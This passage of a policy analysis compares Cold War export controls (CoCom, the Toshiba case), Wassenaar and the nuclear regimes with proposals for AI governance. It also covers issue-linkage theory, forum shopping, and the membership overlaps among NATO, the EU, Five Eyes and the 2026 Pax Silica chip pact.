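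The controls failed in the national licensing offices. The CIA's note had already called reliance on voluntary reporting perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness. In Japan, a trade ministry handled export licensing without checks from any other department. Six officials supervised Norway's licensing system, compared with 488 in the main American licensing office. Neither Norway's NATO membership nor Kongsberg's contract to develop missiles for the US Navy prevented violations. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

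The damage the sale did to Western defences is hard to estimate. King's College London cites figures from $1 billion to $100 billion, and Pentagon officials put the cost of recovering the lost advantage at $25 billion to $30 billion. Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter on their own, so nobody could attribute the whole improvement to Toshiba's machines.

Members of the US Congress reacted angrily when the case became public in 1987, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Legislators proposed banning the Toshiba group's products from the country for two to five years, and Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against it (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Japan had already banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court later fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences.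 Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

The Reagan administration did not want Congress to single out the two firms, arguing in a September 1987 statement (now in the Reagan Library) that the problem was broader than their violations. Japanese officials maintained that stopping such exports was Japan's responsibility and told the Los Angeles Times that American sanctions would set back their efforts (*Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*). Congress imposed a narrower penalty in the 1988 trade act, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and excluding both parent groups from most US government contracts for the same period.

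CoCom had no penalties of its own, so Congress punished a security violation by restricting access to the American market. This issue linkage may have worked, since Japan tightened its export law and agreed to double its licensing staff while the sanctions were still under discussion. But the United States chose the punishment alone, under its own trade law, and only a country whose market the other members needed could have done the same.

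### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994, not long after the Soviet Union collapsed, and set up a broader successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. Russia, one of the countries CoCom had been designed to keep technology from, joined the new body, so it could hardly have been just an enlarged CoCom.

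Wassenaar's participants agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, then apply them through national law. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and no other participant can veto it. Participants do not meet weekly to rule on exceptions. Governments notify each other of certain licences they refuse, to make it harder for a rejected buyer to turn to another country, but another participant can still make the sale.

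Changes to Wassenaar's control lists require consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates. CoCom also required unanimity, but a member could use it to block the sale of an item already on the list, by objecting to an exception. Under Wassenaar, a participant can keep an item from being controlled at all by objecting to its listing. This difference matters most for new technologies, because they are not yet on any list.

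### Four jobs in nuclear energy

Governments divided responsibility for nuclear energy among more bodies than they used for ordinary trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and inspects civilian facilities to check that states are not secretly making weapons. Combining these jobs, though it looks like a conflict of interest, gives states a reason to let inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues list this kind of benefit-sharing as one way security agreements attract members.

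The six founders of the common market also created Euratom in the same year. It supports their civilian nuclear industry and has its own inspectors, whose powers do not cover material that a state is processing for weapons or has placed in a military establishment. This exclusion has a physical boundary, because inspectors can weigh nuclear material and record where it goes. Euratom's role overlapped with the IAEA's, and its members without nuclear weapons resisted a second set of inspections. The two bodies agreed in 1973 that the IAEA would verify Euratom's findings.

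Neither body controlled the sale of nuclear equipment worldwide. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for sales. In 1992 they added a list of dual-use items, after inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's weapons programme. NATO, meanwhile, handled nuclear deterrence. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe, and from 1966 allies discussed policy on them in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

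These bodies had clearer links than NATO had with the European Community. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. Suppliers can then make inspection a condition of sale, and the IAEA's 35-member board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish violators itself, but it supplies evidence to the Council, which can punish them unless a permanent member vetoes the action.

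Iran tested this chain. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed the country's secret nuclear programme. Inspectors then found violations, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and years of sanctions and talks led to the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, partly because, according to Wasil and colleagues, the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Omitting those subjects may have made an agreement possible, but it also gave a later American government grounds for abandoning it.

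### Why dual-use goods needed a third body

In both export controls and nuclear energy, governments ended up with a separate body for questions that fell between defence and trade. CoCom judged whether a firm could sell a computer to a Soviet laboratory. NATO could identify the military advantage its members wanted to keep, but it had no procedure for deciding on individual sales, and the common market's rules for trade in computers did not cover how a Soviet laboratory would use one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a similar role between the agencies that promoted and inspected civilian reactors and the alliance that planned for nuclear war.

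These bodies are thin evidence for a general rule, because largely the same Western governments designed them during the Cold War, and CoCom's history is closely tied to those of NATO and the common market. The pattern still suggests that a plan with only a defence forum and an economic forum is incomplete. A third body would not guarantee success, though. CoCom worked best when its members agreed on which countries to deny technology to, and even then Toshiba got past it with false paperwork.

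*Revising export control lists* (2018), a guide to the main control regimes, points out that companies, regulators and foreign governments interpret the same control lists differently.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most comparisons between AI and an earlier dual-use technology are with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that experts disagree about its risks, and that it is developing quickly and unpredictably.

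Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but it offers little support for copying the institutions. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a similar common interest in restraint.

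CoCom is the closer comparison in some respects. The computers and machine tools it controlled were commercial products, like frontier AI, and governments had to weigh security against lost sales. But CoCom's officials mostly dealt with physical objects. Each of Toshiba's nine-axis machines weighed more than 220 tonnes, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them. An inspector who opened the crates could have exposed the false declaration. Someone can copy a model's files without a ship or an installation crew, although customs officers can still count the chips that run the model.

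CoCom's members could also review their lists on a schedule that would be far too slow for frontier AI. In the early 1980s they reviewed each list every three years, and they moved to continuous reviews only in 1985. The National Academies report that at the same 1985 meeting, members endorsed work on how to control exports of intangible technical know-how. Wrubel observed four years later that Soviet agencies had become less interested in stealing finished products than in learning how to make them. Controlling know-how was the part of CoCom's work that most resembled controlling an AI model, and members took it up only after 35 years of listing machines.

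## When separate forums help bargaining and when they weaken it

In the Toshiba case, the United States used access to its market to punish a breach of security rules. If it could not have used trade this way, it would have had much less to threaten. The theory of issue linkage explains why a threat in one area can sustain an agreement in another, and how linking issues can cause the collapse of an agreement that would have survived on its own.

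### The condition for an agreement to last

No world government enforces agreements between states, so an agreement lasts only while each member expects to do better by keeping it. Economists usually write this condition as

g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] × L

The gain from cheating, g, is the one-time gain a government gets by breaking its promise while the others still keep theirs. L is what it then loses in every later period because the others have stopped cooperating. δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the government puts on the next period compared with the present one. An impatient government has a low δ. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, points out that a government also has a low δ if it expects the relationship to end soon.

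The fraction adds up all the future losses. If δ is 0.6, a loss of 1 in the next period counts as 0.6 today, the same loss one period later counts as 0.36, then 0.216, and so on, for a total of 1.5. A government with this δ will therefore keep its promise as long as cheating gains it no more than 1.5 times what it would lose per period.

Suppose two governments have one agreement on trade and another on AI security. A government that cheats on trade, perhaps through a hidden subsidy, gains 3 immediately and loses 4 in each later period. A government that cheats on security, perhaps by letting a firm sell restricted chips, gains 5 immediately and loses 2 in each later period through reduced intelligence and technical help. The numbers are invented, but cheating on security often brings a large immediate gain and a modest penalty.

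| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 3 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | Holds |
| Security alone | 5 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | Fails |
| Trade and security linked | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1.5 × 6 = 9 | Both hold |
| Security alone, larger temptation | 7 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | Fails |
| Linked, larger temptation | 3 + 7 = 10 | 1.5 × 6 = 9 | Both fail |

When the two agreements are linked, a government that cheats on either loses both, so it might as well cheat on both at once. Its total gain from cheating must therefore be compared with its total loss. In trade, the loss exceeds the gain (6 against 3), and under a link this surplus covers the shortfall in security.

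Now suppose a new generation of chips raises the gain from cheating on security to 7. The surplus from trade no longer covers the shortfall, so the governments lose both security cooperation and the trade agreement. In separate forums, they would have lost only security cooperation.

This failure happens only if the link is rigid, so that countries must cooperate on everything or nothing. Limão proves, for two similar countries, that a flexible link never leaves them worse off than separate agreements, because they can still choose any promises they could have kept separately. In the last row of the table, they could give up on security and keep trade, or they could promise less. If the gain and the loss shrink in proportion, a linked agreement could sustain three quarters of the original security cooperation, with a gain from cheating of 8.25 and a future loss of 8.25. Some rigidity is hard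 to avoid, though, because a threat deters less if everyone expects governments to renegotiate it after a breach.

### Where the idea came from

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained in 1979 how linking issues can help governments reach a deal. Suppose a chip agreement would leave one country better off by 3 and another worse off by 1, and a model-sharing agreement would do the reverse. Each country would reject the agreement that hurts it, but both would gain 2 from a package of the two. Linking issues can provide this benefit without improving enforcement, and vice versa.

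The enforcement argument came from research on price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied firms that compete in several of the same markets, where cheating on a cartel in one market can set off a price war in all of them. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their result with two markets. Firms can keep prices high in the first market if δ, the weight they give future profits, is at least 0.5, but the second requires about 0.707. If they treat the two markets as one, 0.618 is enough for both. Firms with a δ of 0.65 could therefore keep prices high in both markets if they linked them, but only in the first if they kept them separate.

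Giancarlo Spagnolo extended this reasoning from firms to governments, and Limão applied it to agreements on trade and the environment. Both found that simple addition, as in the table, can give the wrong answer.

Limão shows that when two policies do not affect each other, linking them only moves enforcement from one to the other. If trade policy is easier to enforce than environmental policy, countries end up with somewhat higher tariffs and stricter environmental rules. A small tariff does almost no economic harm compared with free trade, but it reduces what a government could gain by cheating, and the agreement can use that slack to enforce the environmental rules. Consumers then pay more for imports, so they may oppose the link even if their country gains overall. Linking trade and AI security could lead allies to tolerate more protectionism in return for tighter controls on model theft.

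Linking two subjects can increase cooperation on both, depending on how the policies interact. In Limão's model of tariffs and pollution taxes, this requires, among other things, that pollution crosses borders, that governments care enough about it, and that import-competing industries don't have too much political power.

In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo calls two agreements substitutes if a government that lost one would miss the other more. Linking substitutes creates extra deterrence. Linking complements weakens deterrence, because a government that has lost one agreement has less to lose from the other. Chip trade and security cooperation may well be complements, since warnings about attacks on data centres are worth less to a country that can no longer buy chips to fill them. If losing both agreements in the example reduced a government's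 payoff by 5 per period instead of 6, the future loss would be 7.5, too little to deter a government that could gain 8 by breaking them. Spagnolo suggests that in such cases governments may do better to delegate the policies to different independent agencies.

### What has to be true for a link to work

The example assumes that the same governments belong to both forums. A country outside the trade agreement has no trade benefits to lose, so members cannot use trade to hold it to its security commitments. Paola Conconi and Carlo Perroni modeled a related problem in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), where countries can sign separate agreements on different subjects with different partners. In the model, requiring every agreement to cover several subjects can help cooperation, harm it, or make no difference.

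Governments must also be able to detect cheating. They can look up a tariff, but a company can hide a banned export, as Toshiba did when it fooled a trade ministry with false paperwork. If a rival obtains a restricted model, allies may not know whether the government responsible for protecting it failed to stop a theft, through carelessness or bad luck, or secretly allowed the transfer.

Thomas shows how a link can spread the damage from such doubts. Two markets might each have a one-in-four chance of a bad period that looks like cheating although nobody has cheated. If firms react in each market separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, breaks down in one with probability 6/16, and breaks down in both with probability 1/16. If a bad period in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of losing both rises to 7/16, while the chance of keeping both stays at 9/16.

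Thomas admits that this response is too crude, since firms could do better by punishing each other less after one bad result and more after two. Even so, he finds that linking a market where cheating is visible with one where it is not may add nothing, and that frequent false alarms in the market where cheating is hidden can destabilise the other. That is a serious problem for a plan to enforce AI security through trade, because it would put at risk the agreement where cheating is visible.

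Finally, the punishment has to be credible. Restricting trade also hurts the country that imposes the restriction, so it may back down or impose only a token measure. A formal procedure can help. Limão notes that the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend its obligations on European intellectual property as retaliation in a dispute over bananas. Ecuador could put pressure on a much larger economy this way because one dispute system covered both trade in goods and intellectual property, whereas no comparable system connects the WTO with NATO.

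Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that institutions make links between issues more credible, and that broader talks help governments overcome domestic opposition to opening farm markets. Her evidence, from American negotiations with Japan and the EU, is indirect because she inferred how closely issues were linked from the setting of the talks rather than recording individual offers.

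### Trade with allies and rivals

The political scientist Joanne Gowa gave another reason to connect the two subjects. Trade makes an economy more efficient, which frees money and workers that a government can use for its armed forces. Economists call this effect a security externality because a firm that sells abroad does not count it in its profits. The customer's extra strength also helps the seller's country if the customer is an ally, but a sale to a rival helps arm a possible enemy.

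Gowa and Edward Mansfield used this argument in 1993 to explain why allies should find it easier than rivals to keep tariffs low. L is larger between allies because ending trade would weaken the alliance as well as reduce income. It is smaller between rivals because a government that gives up the trade also gets a weaker opponent.

Not every alliance creates the same incentive. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, argues that a partner's extra strength is a benefit only if the two countries have promised to defend each other. He found more trade between members of defence pacts, but no clear difference between trade among members of looser alliances and trade between countries with no alliance. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that NATO membership raises long-run trade between two countries by 12 to 27 percent. Countries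 that trade heavily may also be more likely to become allies, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra trade an alliance causes.

The security externality is more direct with frontier AI. A rival that sells more shoes gains military strength only if it taxes the profits and spends them on its army, whereas a rival that buys advanced chips can use them for military work immediately. Gowa's argument therefore supports special treatment for a small number of products better than it supports putting all trade under a security body. It also shows why an ordinary trade forum handles those products badly. The WTO's basic rule is that a member should treat all other members' goods equally, but the argument calls for treating allies and rivals differently.

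An ally that sells chips to a rival has an incentive to ignore the risk to the alliance, because its own firm keeps the profit while all the allies share the risk. CoCom's members faced this problem with machine tools, and each had a reason to want strict rules for the others.

### Evidence from European alliances

The best evidence on linking defence with trade predates both NATO and the WTO. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at signed treaties, which cannot show whether a trade offer helped secure a signature. Poast used diplomatic histories to add talks that ended without a treaty. He compared negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, matching them on features such as the number of states and the size of their armies.

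An offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because historians may not have recorded some of the offers made in failed talks. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, reports that the effect could be at most 23 points after allowing for missing offers.

The estimate also rests on very few cases. Of the 308 negotiations Poast identified between 1815 and 1945, 127 failed. Only 12 included a trade offer, and another 8 included an offer of aid. Governments may have offered trade mainly when they already expected to agree, and matching cannot correct for this if the data do not capture signs of that expectation. Sceptics have raised this objection to linkage in general, and some add that the other side may read an offer as weakness.

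The result reverses for 1815 to 1859, when trade offers were associated with a 51-percentage-point lower probability of agreement, though Poast warns that the sample is small. His explanation is that many governments did not yet see free trade as a benefit and suspected Britain of promoting it for its own advantage. Britain and France signed the first major European free-trade treaty in 1860, and attitudes changed. If he is right, a trade concession helps a security negotiation only when the other side wants it. Access to American AI models could be a strong inducement today, but less so for a government that fears becoming dependent on them.

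In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast also examined whether linked alliances lasted. He studied buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and struggle to find reliable allies because they are so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often to take advantage of them.

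Trade seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Trading for Security*, Long and Leeds (2006) compared trade among European states before the Second World War, separating alliances that promised economic cooperation from those that did not. Allies that had made such a promise traded more with each other than non-allies or other allies did. The other allies did not trade detectably more than non-allies. This makes it doubtful that an alliance increases trade by itself. The economic clauses may not have caused the extra trade either, because states that already wanted to trade may have been the ones that wrote them into their treaties.

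These studies support linking the two subjects, but mostly in a form that a modern AI plan would not use. They concern governments that put promises on both into a single bargain, often between two or three states. A similar bargain among all NATO members would need far more signatures, and because EU countries negotiate trade jointly, it would involve officials with no authority over defence. Trade offers may also matter less than other factors. According to ISSF, a forum for research on international security, Poast's later book explains the success of alliance talks by whether the parties' war plans were compatible and whether they had attractive alternatives.

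### One institution for AI or several

The debate over AI institutions involves some of the same trade-offs, but focuses more on speed, expertise and membership than on punishment. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a regime complex for AI, defend a division of labour. Governments need to understand the science better, widen access and regulate military use at the same time, and no single body is likely to do all three well. Separate bodies can also start with voluntary principles, without waiting for a treaty, and revise them as the technology changes. Climate policy works roughly this way, with different bodies for scientific assessment, treaties and finance.

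The main objection to separate forums is that somebody has to coordinate them. Klein and Patrick recognise this, and cite cyberspace as an example of how badly a divided system can work when the major powers disagree. They propose that countries negotiate shared principles from the start. That would make the bodies more consistent, but it would not give a security body any means of punishing a breach. Governments would still have to decide whether a violation in one forum has consequences in another.

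*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work by function among four possible institutions. One would set safety standards and might check compliance, another would spread access to advanced models, a third would assess the science, and a fourth would conduct safety research. These functions don't divide neatly into security and economics, because safety standards can protect consumers and also keep a model from helping an attacker. The paper suggests, more speculatively, that access to the technology could encourage countries to join a system of rules. If so, the body that grants access would need to know whether a country was following the standards, and be willing to refuse access if it wasn't.

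"Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz includes in her review, links security and economic issues in a single agreement. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits, while jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs such as chips to countries that stayed out. The arrangement would give members something substantial to lose, but it could also look like a cartel. Hatz notes that such clubs risk widening global inequality, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear system. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

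In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether AI governance should be centralised, drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It would also be easier for small countries, which cannot send experts to a dozen separate processes. But it could be slow to set up and hard to change. It would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because rules strict enough to matter may drive countries away. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

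This advice is hard to apply because it requires deciding which issues belong together. Frontier AI security and AI trade concern the same models and chips, which is a reason to combine them, but they call for different levels of secrecy and different officials. The options have also narrowed since 2020, because governments have created several bodies and are unlikely to close them all in favour of a new one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp's warning about bad central institutions is still useful for designing links between forums, since a rigid link can have the same fault.

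### Forum shopping

Critics of dispersed governance also worry about forum shopping. Kal Raustiala and David Victor described it in their 2004 study of the rules for plant genetic resources, such as seeds and the genes in them. Trade, biodiversity and agricultural bodies all had a claim to the subject. Countries that wanted strong patents preferred the trade rules, while many developing countries worked through the other bodies to assert rights over plants from their territory. The resulting rules conflicted, and governments often put off resolving the conflicts until they applied the rules.

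Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier later described a wider range of tactics. A state can choose a favourable forum, move a whole subject to another forum, or create a conflicting rule to weaken one it dislikes. They argued that overlapping institutions make it harder to tell which obligation applies, and so give governments more room to interpret the rules in their favour.

Forum shopping weakens enforcement by reducing L, the loss per period from cheating. In the example, a government that cheats on trade loses 4 per period. If it can recover half of that by joining a rival group, the loss falls to 2 and the future cost to 3, which equals the gain from cheating. If the rival group offered any more, the agreement would fail. In AI, a country that loses access to American models may be able to turn to Chinese ones, so an American threat to withhold access deters it less as Chinese models improve.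 Merging forums would not help much, because the alternative supplier would still exist.

The reply to the critics is that governments may have good reason to move a subject to another forum if one government has blocked it for years. Weaker states can use the tactic too, as developing countries did with plant genetic resources. But a large government can usually afford more diplomats, and it can set up a new body if it dislikes the existing ones. Klein and Patrick suggest reducing the competition by including rivals in some discussions, and they approve of Britain's invitation to China to attend its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Such an invitation does little to enforce an agreement, but it gives a rival less reason to build its own forum.

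## Who belongs to which body, and what mismatched membership does

Linking trade to security works only between governments that belong to both bodies, and in AI the memberships often differ. No state is in all five of NATO, the EU, the G7, Five Eyes and Pax Silica, and only the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy are in four.

### Counting the overlaps

Each figure in the table is the number of states that two bodies share. The figure where a body's row meets its own column is its total membership.

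| | NATO | EU | G7 | Five Eyes | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| EU | 23 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| G7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Five Eyes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Pax Silica | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 23 |

Published counts of Pax Silica signatories differ. After the June 2026 summit in Washington, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22, while the Italian outlet Startmag gave 24. The State Department's list seems to support the higher figure. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the department named ten new signatories that week, and 14 governments had signed earlier. Italy signed on 31 July, when the news site Formiche published the text as *Pax Silica, ecco la dichiarazione firmata da Usa e Italia* (2026). That makes 25, which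 matches the August figure in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

The table counts the 23 states that these and other reports name, but not the EU, which also signed. Some lists add El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal. If Portugal has signed, Pax Silica shares ten members with NATO and seven with the EU.

The bodies also differ in how much of the chip supply their members control. Four places outside the United States control steps in chip production that AI developers cannot easily do without.

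| | Part in making AI chips | NATO | EU | G7 | Five Eyes | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's most advanced processors | No | No | No | No | Endorsed the principles but did not sign |
| Japan | Makes about half of the silicon wafers for advanced electronics | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Makes most of the fast memory that AI processors need | No | No | No | No | Yes |
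| Netherlands | Makes the machines that print the finest circuits | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, since June 2026 |

The figure for wafers comes from the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, which attributes that half to two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO. A single company, ASML, makes the Dutch machines. Adding the United States, which designs most AI chips, brings the list to the five governments that a group most needs if it wants to control the supply. Four of them have signed Pax Silica. NATO and the G7 have two each, and the EU and Five Eyes have one each.

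### How Turkey and Cyprus limit EU–NATO cooperation

A dispute between Turkey and Cyprus has limited what NATO and the EU can do together for more than twenty years, even though their 23 shared members and Brussels headquarters should make joint work on AI security easy to arrange. Turkey is in NATO but not the EU, and Cyprus is in the EU but not NATO. Turkish troops invaded the island in 1974, after a coup that Greece's military rulers had backed, and they still hold the north. Turkey does not recognise the Cypriot government.

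The two organisations had intended to work closely. In March 2003 they completed Berlin Plus, a package of agreements named after a 1996 meeting of NATO ministers in Berlin. European governments did not want to pay for a second set of military headquarters, so the package lets the EU run operations with NATO's planners, command staff and shared equipment. One of the agreements sets rules for exchanging classified information.

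Turkey had held up the deal, partly because it feared that the EU might use NATO's resources against Turkish interests. To reassure it, EU leaders accepted in December 2002 that Berlin Plus would cover only EU members that belonged to NATO or its Partnership for Peace, a programme for non-members, and that had a security agreement with the alliance. Cyprus met neither condition when it joined the EU in 2004, and it cannot easily meet them now, because NATO admits partners by consensus and Turkey can refuse. Malta joined the partnership in 2008, which left Cyprus as the only EU member outside the arrangements.

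Turkey objects to Cyprus attending formal meetings of NATO and EU ambassadors that involve NATO secrets. Cyprus, usually with Greek support, objects to the EU formally discussing wider subjects without one of its own members. Each can block decisions in its own organisation, so for years the ambassadors could formally discuss only the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia, which the EU took over from NATO in 2004 under Berlin Plus. The EU has used Berlin Plus only one other time, in what is now North Macedonia.

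In 2007 the EU sent police trainers to Afghanistan, where NATO already had a large force. Because of the dispute, the two organisations could not agree on formal rules for NATO troops to protect the trainers, so the EU had to make separate arrangements with the countries that led military teams in each province.

NATO and EU officials have found ways round the deadlock. They meet informally, and the two organisations issued joint declarations on cooperation in 2016, 2018 and 2023, the last of which covers emerging technologies. Their cyber defence teams have also had a technical arrangement for sharing information since 2016. NATO and EU staff can therefore still hold a workshop on testing AI, but the dispute would be a serious obstacle to a formal joint decision about a dangerous model, especially if the evidence were secret.

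### Where a classified warning would stop

Suppose NATO intelligence officers learn that a hostile state is using a particular commercial model to find weaknesses in power-grid software. The obvious body to warn is the European Commission, whose office is a short drive from NATO headquarters. The Commission supervises that model under the AI Act and can tell the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

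NATO needs its members' agreement to release secrets outside the alliance. Turkey has generally opposed extending the 2003 rules beyond Berlin Plus operations, and a warning about a commercial model falls outside those operations. Germany belongs to both NATO and the EU, and its defence ministry may already have the warning. But whoever issues a classified document normally decides who else may read it, so a German official cannot simply pass the warning to the Commission.

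The officers could send an unclassified summary with the sources removed. That would probably get the Commission to look at the model, but its staff could not check the evidence, and the company might contest an order based on a summary. Preparing the summary also takes time, which matters if an attack is already under way.

Only three of Five Eyes' five members (the United States, Britain and Canada) are in NATO, so a warning they share through Five Eyes may never reach the other 29 NATO allies.

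### Different aims for defence AI

Even without the Cyprus dispute, NATO and the EU might build incompatible military AI. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2026 that the main danger is "unmanaged decoupling" between the two. NATO mainly wants allied forces' systems to exchange data and operate together, while the EU prioritizes its own industry and control over critical technologies. A country in both could buy a European operations-planning system to support EU industry, then find that the system cannot read data from its American ally's system.

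The foundation expects decisions over the next two to three years to settle whether the systems remain compatible. It is also concerned that European armed forces depend heavily on American cloud services, computing power and software. That dependence partly counts against the forecast, because shared suppliers tend to keep systems compatible. The risk of separation would grow as the EU reduced its dependence.

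As a remedy, it proposes a common baseline for responsible military AI that lets each organisation keep its own mandate. Officials could write much of that baseline without exchanging secrets, so the Cyprus dispute would hinder this work less than it would hinder joint work on threats.

### Chip suppliers outside the alliance

Suppose NATO's members agreed to keep advanced AI chips from a rival. The Dutch government could stop the sale of new ASML machines, but the rival could still try to order processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and wafers from Japan. NATO has no authority over those three governments, so the embargo would work only if they chose to join it, and they could ask for something in return. CoCom solved part of this problem by admitting Japan.

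Pax Silica brings most of the suppliers into one forum. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. According to an Atlantic Council analysis from before the June expansion, Washington seemed to choose members for what they could supply. Japan and South Korea offered chipmaking, Australia offered minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which joined in January 2026, offered energy and money. The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign, despite repeated American approaches.

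Taiwan has still not signed the declaration, though Startmag reports that it endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes formal membership awkward in almost any international body. Economic bodies can be more flexible about this than alliances. The WTO admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a separate customs territory, but collective defence treaties have no similar category.

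A senior Commission official signed Pax Silica for the EU in Washington on 23 June, with a mandate from the member states, as Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reported. The Commission had urged governments to join together instead of one at a time, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. France was the loudest sceptic and described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, although it denied that it alone had delayed the mandate. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed for themselves that day. As a result, Germany is oddly represented twice, through its own signature and the EU's, while France is represented only through the EU's.

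The French objection would be stronger if the declaration were legally binding. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission has confirmed it is a non-binding political statement. The article, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, also quotes Fudan University professor Ding Chun, who warns that American pressure could still push Europe into buying more American technology. That pressure already exists outside Pax Silica, so it is hard to say how much signing the declaration adds to it.

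Italy's accession to Pax Silica shows that security disputes can disrupt economic forums too. Foreign Minister Antonio Tajani had planned to sign in June but cancelled his trip after President Trump publicly complained about Italy's lack of support for the war with Iran and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni responded, according to a Reuters report cited in The News International's *Why Italy is joining the US-led Pax Silica AI initiative*. The delay was short, and the Italian government made clear within days that it still wanted to join. The dispute might have done more damage inside an alliance, where the war itself would have been on the agenda.

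Helberg, the American who devised Pax Silica, makes a similar case for keeping to economics. In February he told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had signed the same document for the first time, which he presented as a benefit of bypassing traditional security agreements. Israel had bombed Hamas officials in Qatar's capital five months earlier. It is hard to imagine the two governments joining a defence alliance together, but both can gain from a reliable supply of chips.

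### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica has since moved towards the security work that Helberg's argument left out. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. In it, they call security inseparable from economics and economic security fundamental to national security.

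According to Tulsa Today's copy of the text, the signatories combine security and economics in their definition of sensitive technologies. It covers goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. A technology can therefore qualify on military grounds, economic grounds or both. Officials applying this definition don't have to separate those grounds, as they do under the AI Act's exclusion for military purposes. A second definition covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks, when AI supply chains depend on it.

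The State Department proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on AI supply chains
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience of AI

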